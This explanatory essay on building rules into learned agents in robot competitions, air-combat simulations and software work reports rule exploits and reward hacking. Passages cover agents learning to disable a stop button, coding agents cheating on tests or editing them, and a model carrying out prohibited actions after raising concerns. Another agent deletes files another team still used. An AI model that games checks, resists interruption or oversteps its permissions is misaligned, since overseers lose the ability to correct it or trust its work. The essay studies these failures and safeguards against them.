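Bahnam et al. and Kaufmann et al. describe their software in much more detail than nets, kill switches or who held the switches. The Delft drone weighed 966 grams and reached 28 metres a second, which gave it about as much kinetic energy as it would gain by falling 40 metres. The walls of the hall or arena confined it. Its training also included a boundary, but that boundary affected the reward, and nothing on the real drone enforced it.

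The January 2026 championship ended with an autonomous drone hitting a gate in the deciding heat against Minchan Kim. It is unclear what caused the crash or how the team had trained the controller. *On Your Own* (2025), by a research group in Abu Dhabi, lists safe racing between people and robots among the open questions.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then beat a human F-16 pilot, who flew with a virtual-reality headset, 5–0.

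According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's program flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. Training rules normally bar human pilots from coming within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other or facing off directly. These rules prevent accidents and reflect a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

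In the organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front, though they do not give the distances. The ban on facing off is probably narrower than it sounds, since DARPA's later test flights included nose-to-nose encounters. It may prohibit firing head-on but allow a head-on approach.

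The scoring explains why such attacks paid. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules from the point of view of the Lockheed Martin team. An aircraft damaged its opponent by pointing its nose within one degree of it at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

*D* = (3000 − *d*)/2500,

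so it rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to one unit at 500. A fight ended after 300 seconds or when one aircraft had no health left. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost all its health.

Suppose two aircraft fly at each other with a closing speed of *v* feet a second, and one keeps its aim from 3,000 feet to 500. The total damage is 1250/*v* units, which comes to one unit when *v* is 1,250, or about 425 miles an hour for each aircraft. If one unit is enough for a kill, the aircraft that keeps its aim wins the fight in a single two-second pass. At 1,000 feet, one degree is only about 17 feet (5 metres) to either side, and a person would find it hard to hold their aim that closely. The programs received the exact positions of both aircraft, without the errors of real sensors.

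The gun did no damage at ranges under 500 feet, but the rules that Pope and colleagues describe set no penalty for flying that close and do not mention collisions. Two aircraft closing at 1,250 feet a second cover the last 500 feet in 0.4 seconds. The simulator therefore gave a program a strong incentive to continue a head-on attack down to 500 feet and almost none to turn away earlier.

Neither account includes Heron's reward function, but Lockheed Martin's shows how easily training can produce this behaviour. The company's program switched between three learned controllers. One earned reward for getting behind its opponent, the position fighter pilots traditionally want. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent, whichever way it faced, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. All three also lost reward for flying too low, because the contest had a rule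 against it.

Heron's program followed the contest's rules and did what the scoring rewarded, but the scoring left out a limit that every fighter pilot knows. The pilot, Banger, began with tactics like those F-16 pilots learn and lost quickly. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the first passes by turning sharply out of the plane of the attack, but still lost.

Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different models of graphics processor. The differences were around a millionth, but the program acted 50 times a second, and they built up enough to turn some wins into losses. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. An inspector who tests such a controller on one computer has not tested exactly what it will do on another.

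### Putting the rules back in the X-62A

DARPA next put learned programs in a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The first flights, in December 2022, were against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the aircraft flew its first dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programs had not learned in simulation to avoid overloading the airframe, so the engineers added its structural limits before the live dogfights. The programs also had to follow the training rules for human pilots and limits meant to prevent collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The aircraft flew defensively at first and only later attacked.

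Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI by a separate means (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), but they never had to during the dogfights. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, and a safety pilot would have had very little time to notice a mistake and take over. Keeping four times the usual minimum distance probably did more to prevent a collision than the option to disengage the AI could have.

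A safety pilot is more useful against faults that develop slowly. This programme had many opportunities to introduce faults, because the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes how they updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. FIRST also lets teams change their code between matches, but its robots are on the ground, so it can switch off their motors without the risk of a fall that an aircraft would face.

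DARPA said the AI had not violated the training rules in these tests. This is the programme's own assessment, and the results of the dogfights are classified, so outsiders can't tell how often the programs came close to a limit, or whether the program that had to keep its distance still beat human pilots.

The same aircraft has since carried a software filter that overrides dangerous commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. A human pilot gave the commands in those tests, so they do not show how the filter would perform with a learned controller that had trained against it.

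### Racing manners in Gran Turismo

Motor racing has etiquette that is hard to put into a formula. Drivers may fight closely for a corner, but they should not gain a place by shoving another car aside. In 2022, Sony AI presented Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that learned to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Before it could learn, its developers had to express this etiquette in numbers.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the parts of Sophy's reward. The program earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, and lost some for leaving the track, hitting a wall, losing a place or steering too abruptly. Two penalties dealt with other cars. One applied to every collision, whoever caused it. The other applied only when a formula put the blame on Sophy, and it grew with the square of the difference between the cars' velocities. For a collision that was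 Sophy's fault, the cost was in effect

*c* + *k*|**v**₁ − **v**₂|²,

where *c* and *k* are constants that the developers choose.

Without *c*, a bump at 1 metre a second would incur a hundredth of the penalty for one at 10, so a program could push its way past other cars gently. But *c* also penalises a driver who is hit from behind, and if it is too large, the program may learn to avoid close racing. RoboCup's Small Size League also assigns blame by formula, but it does not punish gentle contacts.

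Sophy raced a team of cars against leading human drivers twice in 2021. The human team won in July, and Sophy's team won in October after more training. The results alone do not show whether Sophy's team won the second time because it drove more courteously or because it drove faster.

Collision time, the time a car spends in contact with others, is a more direct measure. A later program learned to drive in Gran Turismo 7 from camera images. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that on the Sarthe circuit the program beat most of the results of the human champion Mikail Hizal, but had a higher collision time. The developers had picked a version whose collision time was below the worst they had seen from a person. That limit evidently allowed more contact than a champion normally makes. Sophy had a lower collision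 time than the newer program because it received precise information about the other cars' positions.

### Learned skills in RoboCup

In RoboCup's 3D simulation league, teams of eleven simulated humanoids play on a 30 by 20 metre pitch. Simulated play can't injure anyone or damage a robot, so teams can train for as long as they like. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) credits RoboCup's simulated soccer with pioneering reinforcement learning in the competition.

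FC Portugal, a team in this league, developed a dribble that kept the ball very close to the robot. Opponents could hardly take the ball without running into the dribbler, which is a charging foul, so a rule that protected robots from collisions also made the dribbler nearly unstoppable.

For 2023, the league's technical committee introduced a rule against holding the ball, specifically to prevent this dribble. According to *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023), a robot commits a foul if it keeps the ball within 12 cm of itself for more than five seconds while no opponent is closer than 75 cm. Because the simulator has the exact positions of the robots and the ball, it can enforce such a rule without a referee's judgement.

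Training can also exploit an exact threshold by finding behavior that only just complies. A robot that let the ball roll 13 cm away every few seconds might satisfy the rule and still keep the ball from its opponents. That would defeat the rule's purpose only if the ball stayed out of opponents' reach, which the rule does not measure. The committee targeted only the first version of the dribble, so the team evidently developed another later.

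The league's simulator can also call a foul for self-collision, when parts of a robot's body run into each other. If the simulated body allows the legs to overlap, training might well produce a gait in which they do, and a real robot could not copy it. A trained gait may have prompted this rule, but that is a guess. The 2023 dribble is a better-documented case of the league responding to a team's behaviour.

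Training can find fewer impossible movements on physical humanoids, because real legs cannot pass through each other. Teams still train mostly in simulation and must then deal with poorer sensors and less predictable ground contact on the real robots. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) addresses this problem. In 2026, the UT Austin team used reinforcement learning for moving and finding the ball.

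RoboCup's rules on foot size, buttons and outside transmissions apply equally to learned and hand-written gaits. It is not clear that learned walking led to any new safety rule for humanoids in 2025 or 2026. Falls per hour would be a useful way to compare the two kinds of walking, especially for the largest robots, but match reports usually give goals rather than falls.

### What human competitors take for granted

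A human fighter pilot knows about debris, wants to survive and has spent years under rules about distance. Banger brought all of this to AlphaDogfight, even while sitting safely in a room, and the simulator did not have to include it. Heron's program had only the simulator and its reward. The Delft controller that overheated its motors likewise had only its simulator and reward. An engineer flying the drone by hand would probably have heard or smelled the trouble and eased off.

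Human designers find gaps in the rules by looking for them. Team 71 must have realised that metal bristles would make its robot almost impossible to push, and FIRST could have asked the students what they had in mind. A learned controller can end up with an equally effective trick that nobody looked for, and its engineers may first discover the trick when they watch the controller perform. DeMay and colleagues warn that adding reward terms for good behaviour, which developers often do to speed up training, tends to encourage behaviour that nobody intended.

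The distinction is less clear when the engineers know about the gap. The Delft team knew that its drone could not avoid other drones and entered it in the four-drone race anyway. Lockheed Martin's engineers named one of their controllers the "aggressive shooter" and had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recordings of it. Neither team broke a rule, but if a rule had banned such conduct, a referee would have had good grounds to hold the team responsible, because the consequences were foreseeable. The FIRST Tech Challenge now treats reckless actions with foreseeable consequences as strategic, and a referee could apply the same test to a team's choice of reward and simulator.

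To do that, the referee would need to see how the team trained its controller, which competitions rarely require. Most public information comes from successful teams or event organisers, and it consists largely of lap times, wins and kill ratios. It seldom includes near misses, so a drone that regularly passed a few centimetres from its opponents would have the same record as one that kept well clear, if it had never hit one.

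## Turning a written rule into a constraint on a learned agent

To hold a team responsible for its training, a referee would have to find out where the team built each rule into its system. A team can put a rule in the reward, a limit on the training procedure, software that checks the controller's commands, or the robot's physical structure. These options provide very different guarantees, even for a rule as simple as a height limit.

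Rule R107 of FIRST's 2026 game limits a robot's height to 30 inches (76 cm). FIRST measures the height as if the robot were resting on a flat floor, even when it is tilted or hanging from the tower, so the result depends only on the robot's own shape. Imagine a robot whose only tall part is a 20-inch arm on a pivot 15 inches above the floor. With the arm raised to an angle *φ* above the horizontal, the robot's height in inches is

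*h* = 15 + 20 sin *φ*.

The arm reaches the limit at about 49 degrees, and when it points straight up the robot is 5 inches too tall. A single sensor on the pivot is enough to calculate *h*. A rule against hitting opponents would be much harder to encode, because the robot would need to detect them and predict their movements.

| Encoding | What must be sensed | What enforces it | Breaches that remain possible | What is guaranteed |
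|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Height, in the simulator | The training procedure | Any that pay, or that training did not cover | Nothing during a match |
| Constrained decision process | Height, averaged over many simulated matches | The training procedure | Rare large ones | At best, a limit on the average in the simulator |
| Shield | Height and speed, on the robot | Software outside the learned controller | Those caused by a bad sensor, a wrong model or a collision | The limit holds at every moment if sensors and model are right |
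| Mechanical stop | Nothing | A piece of metal | Those that follow if the metal bends or breaks | The limit holds for any program while the metal does |

### A penalty in the reward

The team can subtract reward whenever the simulated robot is too tall:

*r*′ = *r* − *λ* max(0, *h* − 30),

where *r* is the ordinary reward at each time step and *λ* is the price of one inch for one step. The simulator knows the arm's exact angle, so it catches every breach, which a referee at the edge of the field cannot do.

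Suppose the controller acts 50 times a second, and holding the arm straight up for two seconds would let the robot climb one level higher, for 10 more points. The penalty for the breach is 5 × 100 × *λ* points, so the robot gains points overall unless *λ* is at least 0.02. A team deciding whether to commit a foul can make the same calculation. With *λ* at 0.02, however, the penalty for extending half an inch over the limit for a fifth of a second is only 0.1 points. FIRST would give the opponents 15 points for such a breach if the robot gained a strategic benefit from it.

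The team therefore has to match the formula to FIRST's penalties, which changed during the season. Under FIRST's *Team Update 06* (30 January 2026), extending too far was a minor foul, or a major foul if the robot benefited strategically. A later version of the manual made it a major foul unless an exception applied, and added an exception for momentary breaches without strategic benefit. A team that had trained its controller on the January penalties would have had to change the formula and retrain it.

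The penalty has no effect once training is over. The controller will probably keep the arm low in situations like those in the simulator, but nothing checks the height during a match. If the pivot sensor slips, the controller may raise the arm too far without any sign that something is wrong.

### A limit on average cost

Developers often do not know what price to set but have some idea of how much violation they could tolerate. A constrained decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman, lets them specify that amount directly. The training procedure has to

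maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*,

where *R* is the total reward in a match, *C* is the total cost, *d* is the allowance and E means the average over many matches. For the height limit, *C* could be the number of inches above 30 multiplied by the number of seconds the robot stays there.

A common way to solve this problem is to let the price adjust itself. After each batch of simulated matches, the procedure updates

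*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*C̄* − *d*)),

where *C̄* is the average cost in the batch and *η* is a small step size. The price rises while the robot exceeds its allowance and falls when it stays below it. This saves the developers from guessing *λ*, but the constraint still acts only during training.

It also restricts only the average. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 inch-seconds per match. One controller exceeds the limit by a tenth of an inch for one second in every match. Another obeys the rule in 99 matches out of 100 and in the remaining one holds its arm straight up for two seconds, at a cost of 10 inch-seconds. Both have an average cost of exactly 0.1, so both satisfy the constraint. In general, the constraint guarantees only that

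P(*C* ≥ *c*) ≤ *d*/*c*,

which allows a breach of any size as long as it is rare enough.

Training can reward these breaches, so they need not be accidents. If the illegal climb earns 10 extra points and the reward includes no other penalty for it, a controller that uses it in 1% of matches gains an average of 0.1 points per match. The best solution to the constrained problem therefore breaks the rule as often as the constraint allows. If the controller can distinguish between situations, it will break the rule where doing so earns the most points, perhaps in close matches.

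A developer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 2% of matches, which is 0.1 for the controller with constant small breaches and 5 for the one with rare large ones. Setting *d* to zero would forbid all breaches, since *C* cannot be negative, but training covers only a finite number of matches. Even 300 simulated matches without a breach would show only that the true breach rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a real robot might play 30 matches in a season.

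### Shields

A shield is software between the learned controller and the motors. It predicts the effect of each command the controller proposes, then either passes the command on or replaces it with a safe one. Engineers use the broader term "runtime assurance" for systems that monitor a running controller and take over when necessary.

A height shield cannot simply wait until the arm reaches 30 inches, because a moving arm takes time to stop. If the top of the arm is rising at speed *v*, the brakes can slow it at a rate *a* and the system takes a time *τ* to react, the shield has to keep

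*h* + *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ 30.

At 40 inches a second, with braking at 400 inches per second squared and a delay of a fiftieth of a second, the arm needs 2.8 inches to stop, so the shield must act at 27.2 inches to keep it within the 30-inch limit. An arm rising at full speed at 29 inches is still legal, but no command can stop it in time. The shield therefore has to keep the robot within a smaller set of states, called a controlled invariant set, from which a safe command is always available.

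*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) distinguishes several ways to build such a system. The original shields are monitors that engineers derive from a formal specification, so they are correct by construction. Model predictive shielding switches to a backup controller whenever it cannot confirm that the robot could recover from the proposed action. A predictive safety filter solves a small planning problem for every command to check that the robot could continue safely afterward.

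A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. For the arm, the condition would be

d*h*/d*t* ≤ *κ*(30 − *h*).

With *κ* = 5 per second, the arm may rise at no more than 10 inches per second when it is at 28 inches, and this maximum speed decreases as the arm gets higher. If the model is accurate and the motors can always slow the arm enough to meet the condition, the arm never crosses the limit.

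The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the measurements. If the pivot sensor is off by two degrees near the limit, the height is off by almost half an inch, so the team needs at least that much extra margin. An opponent could also push the arm up faster than the motors can resist. On a FIRST robot, the shield would be part of the team's own code, and the team could even delete it by accident between matches, so FIRST could not rely on the shield as it relies on the trusted layer.

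### How well shields have worked

Recent results are encouraging, but most come from simulations, and few of the shields have a guarantee as strong as the one for the arm. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a shield on LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot arm must avoid obstacles and people's hands. The benchmark's developers had trained the arm's controller on 19,664 demonstrations of safe behaviour, but it still committed a violation in 52.6% of episodes. The shield reduced this to 6.1%, while an adapted version of an earlier safety system reduced it to 37.7%.

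*CarryOn* also describes a test on a real robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. In 20 attempts with an obstacle added, the robot never completed the task without touching the obstacle. With the shield, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, though that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

Violating a rule in 6.1% of episodes would be too often for most safety rules. A competition robot that broke a rule in its matches at that rate would have an 85% chance of doing so at least once in a 30-match season. Limiting the arm's height is easier than preventing collisions, because one sensor measures height directly, while a shield against collisions depends on knowing where the obstacles are.

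*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used much simpler worlds, in which an agent moves around a grid and may slip into lava. The shield calculated the risk of each action and blocked those above a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. With either threshold, the agent earned high reward early in training and committed few violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it fell into the lava throughout training, so its score alone would not have revealed the problem.

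A risk threshold for each action can still allow considerable total risk. If an agent took 100 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.5%. At 1% per action, it would be 63%.

For complicated robots, engineers may not have a model accurate enough to derive a shield, so some train the shield too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trained a shield for simulated robots with more than 40 sensor readings, without using any information about their dynamics. The learned shield made violations much less frequent during training but had no formal guarantee.

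*FAITH* (2026) applied a learned filter to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. The controller trained with the filter in place and earned reward only for its task, so it did not have to balance safety against reward. When the filter finds no safe action, it looks for the action with the least predicted harm. In a demonstration, the robot recovered its balance after a light push while avoiding boxes around it.

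The researchers report no failure rates for the real robot and did not measure how sensor noise or delays affected it. The robot's laser scanner updates ten times a second and its controller acts 50 times a second, so the controller uses each scan for about five actions. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 cm between scans.

Shields also need a fallback for when the agent leaves the safe set. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the filter works only inside a region that the method has certified, and the program ends or resets the run when the agent leaves that region. That works in a simulator, but a real robot needs a safe state to go to instead, and a humanoid or drone may not have a good one.

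### A mechanical stop

A steel block that stops the arm at 49 degrees needs no sensor, computer or model, and it works whatever program controls the arm. An inspector can check it by pushing the arm up by hand.

The block limits one joint. If the arm also had an elbow, the robot's height would depend on two angles. A block at the shoulder that kept every elbow position legal would then also rule out many legal poses. A shield could allow those poses because it calculates the height from both angles. No block on the robot would help enforce the rule against crossing the centre line, because that rule limits the robot's position on the field.

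A metal restraint can also break, and Team Update 06 gives the example of a robot that loses its height restraint in a collision. FIRST does not penalise the robot for being too tall unless it uses the extra length to climb the tower. A human driver who saw the damage could decide not to climb. A learned controller might have learned in training to drive the arm upwards at full power and let the restraint stop it. With the restraint gone, the same command would raise the arm too far, and the robot might commit a major foul by using the extra length to climb.

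A team could guard against this by combining the methods. It could break the simulated block in some training runs and penalise the extra height, so that the controller learns not to depend on the block. It could also add a shield that reads the pivot sensor. Each method would cover some failures of the others, though a slipped sensor could still give both the controller and the shield a wrong reading.

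### When an agent gains by avoiding a stop

These encodings restrict what an agent does while it is running. A stop command interrupts the agent, and an agent that keeps learning may learn from the interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) consider an agent that expects reward from something its operators want to stop. It may eventually learn to prevent the interruption, for example by disabling the stop button.

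Suppose the agent expects a total reward of *V*c if it continues and *V*s if someone stops it. An action that lowers the chance of a stop by Δ*p* and costs *k* in reward pays if

Δ*p* × (*V*c − *V*s) > *k*.

If a stop would lose the agent 60 points, lowering the chance of a stop from 10% to 5% is worth up to 3 points. If a pause loses the agent nothing, *V*s equals *V*c, and the agent gains nothing by avoiding it. DARPA came close to this for its human teams when it subtracted paused time from a vehicle's result. If the compensation for a stop is too generous, *V*s is larger than *V*c, and the agent gains by getting itself stopped.

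If a pause doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent is indifferent to the button and has no reason to protect it. If the quickest route ran over the button's cable, the agent would take it. The developers would need to add a separate penalty for damaging the cable or put the cable out of reach, as FIRST does with its trusted layer.

Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that make the agent neither avoid nor seek interruptions. They treat an interruption as a period in which someone else chooses the agent's actions. Whether this distorts what the agent learns depends on how the method estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, uses

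reward now + value of the *best* next action,

while a related method called Sarsa uses

reward now + value of the next action *actually taken*.

A hypothetical robot can earn 10 points on a route through the middle of the field or 7 along the edge. Officials stop half of its runs through the middle, and those runs earn nothing. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values the middle route at 5, so the robot learns to take the edge. Q-learning values the middle route at 10 because it updates from the best next action, which is still to drive on, even when officials force the robot to stop. A robot trained with Q-learning therefore does not learn to avoid the officials.

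Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense and that Sarsa needs only a small change. They extend the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, in a very general class of deterministic environments. The agent must still act without interruption often enough to learn the value of its actions.

Many learned robot controllers use other methods. *FAITH*, for example, uses PPO, a popular method that learns from the results of the actions the robot took. If training included stops that reduced its reward, the controller could develop the same bias as one trained with Sarsa, unless the engineers removed the stopped periods from the data. A controller trained without stops doesn't develop this bias, but it may behave oddly when it starts moving again after one.

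In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an agent a reason to let a person switch it off. Their robot is uncertain how much the person would value its planned action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide. If *U* is the action's value to the person and switching off is worth zero, letting a perfectly rational person decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is at least as much as either other option.

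Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 30 points and a 20% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 14 on average. If the person permits the action only when it is good, waiting is worth 24. The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes, and disappears if they choose wrongly more than about 29% of the time. It also disappears if the robot is certain that its action is good.

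Most controllers trained on a fixed reward are in effect certain in this way. They have only the reward formula, and they are not trained to treat a person reaching for the button as evidence that the formula is wrong. A drone approaching a gate at 28 metres a second also has no time to wait for a decision.

### Evidence from software agents

Many AI systems now act as software agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the agents sometimes find shortcuts that pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is similar to exploiting a rule in a competition.

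Agents from different developers behave differently under the same rules, as we would expect if rule exploits depend on training. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

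The estimates are too rough to rank the best models reliably. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is also 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far larger than the uncertainty. All the models had the opportunity to cheat, so much of the difference probably comes from how developers trained them, although their abilities differ too.

A written rule alone is not enough to constrain an agent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised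 concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

Breaches are a problem to detect here, as they are for referees. AISI used another language model to read the records and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them. The benchmark also tests whether written instructions prevent exploits that they do not mention, as a catch-all rule is meant to do in a competition.

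### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

FIRST's trusted layer can switch off all of a robot's motors at once. A software agent may have access to a company's files, email, payment system and several rented computers. Stopping its main program does not recall a message it has sent or necessarily end a job it has started on another machine. If an operator has to close 20 separate channels, and each closure has an independent 99% chance of working, the chance that all 20 work is about 82%. The nearest equivalent to a trusted layer would be a gateway that handles every outside action and can block them all at once. An agent that could change its own permissions might weaken the oversight that such a gateway depends on.

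Software agents can act faster than anyone can judge their actions. An agent that issues one command a second will issue 30 more while a supervisor takes half a minute to read the log and react. But a program is easier to pause than a drone, which falls if its motors stop in flight. A FIRST referee cannot pause a match to decide whether a robot may raise its arm, but developers can let a software agent read and draft freely and make it wait for approval before it deletes a shared file or sends money.

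A robot can set off a scoring sensor but cannot edit the referee's notes, whereas a coding agent may be able to change the tests that decide whether its work passes. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes agents that solved test problems with information they were not supposed to have. Developers can keep the tests and answers on a machine the agent cannot access. This is more reliable than a penalty for tampering, and it resembles FIRST's practice of keeping the match computer away from the teams.

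Rules for software agents are also harder to express as measurements. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. A shield could easily block the deletion of any file that is over a certain size or belongs to someone else. To allow useful deletions and block harmful ones, it would need a record of which files people still needed, which the computer may not have.

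The threat of disqualification works on students because they want to play the next match. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how AI agents respond when they see another agent's cheating rejected. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. When agents of one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated.

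In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Other agents could see the cheats in a shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 agents cheated anyway. They may have copied the method because the test was faulty and every honest solution failed it. A rejected cheat was penalized no more than a rejected honest solution, so the threat of rejection gave them little reason not to cheat.

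Acceptance had a much stronger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. Even without an example to copy, one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of cheats from 4 to 30 out of 68. A warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating. With one cheater in the group, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

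Competitions deter teams partly by punishing others in public. Vaid's results suggest that showing an agent a punished violation can also teach it how to commit that violation, so a developer might do better to remove the example from the shared record. Disqualification may still deter the companies that train the agents. Gray Swan publishes its results by name, so a developer whose model cheats in half of its runs may lose customers and has a reason to change the training.

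### Reasons and firm rules in Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that the model can apply the reasons to situations nobody listed, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

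Competition organisers have faced the same choice between following a rule's exact text and following its purpose. By Kaplow's argument, they should leave rare cases to judgement. Anthropic's firm rules still make sense if the harm from one misjudgement could outweigh the time saved by not writing them.

A firm rule in a training document can make a violation much less likely, but unlike a steel block, it does not physically prevent one. The constitution acts through training, so its closest equivalent for the height limit is a penalty in the reward. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5%, and the same model cheated in about 4% of runs in Gray Swan's broader set of scenarios. A company that could not accept that rate for deleting other people's files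 would have to withhold permission to delete them.
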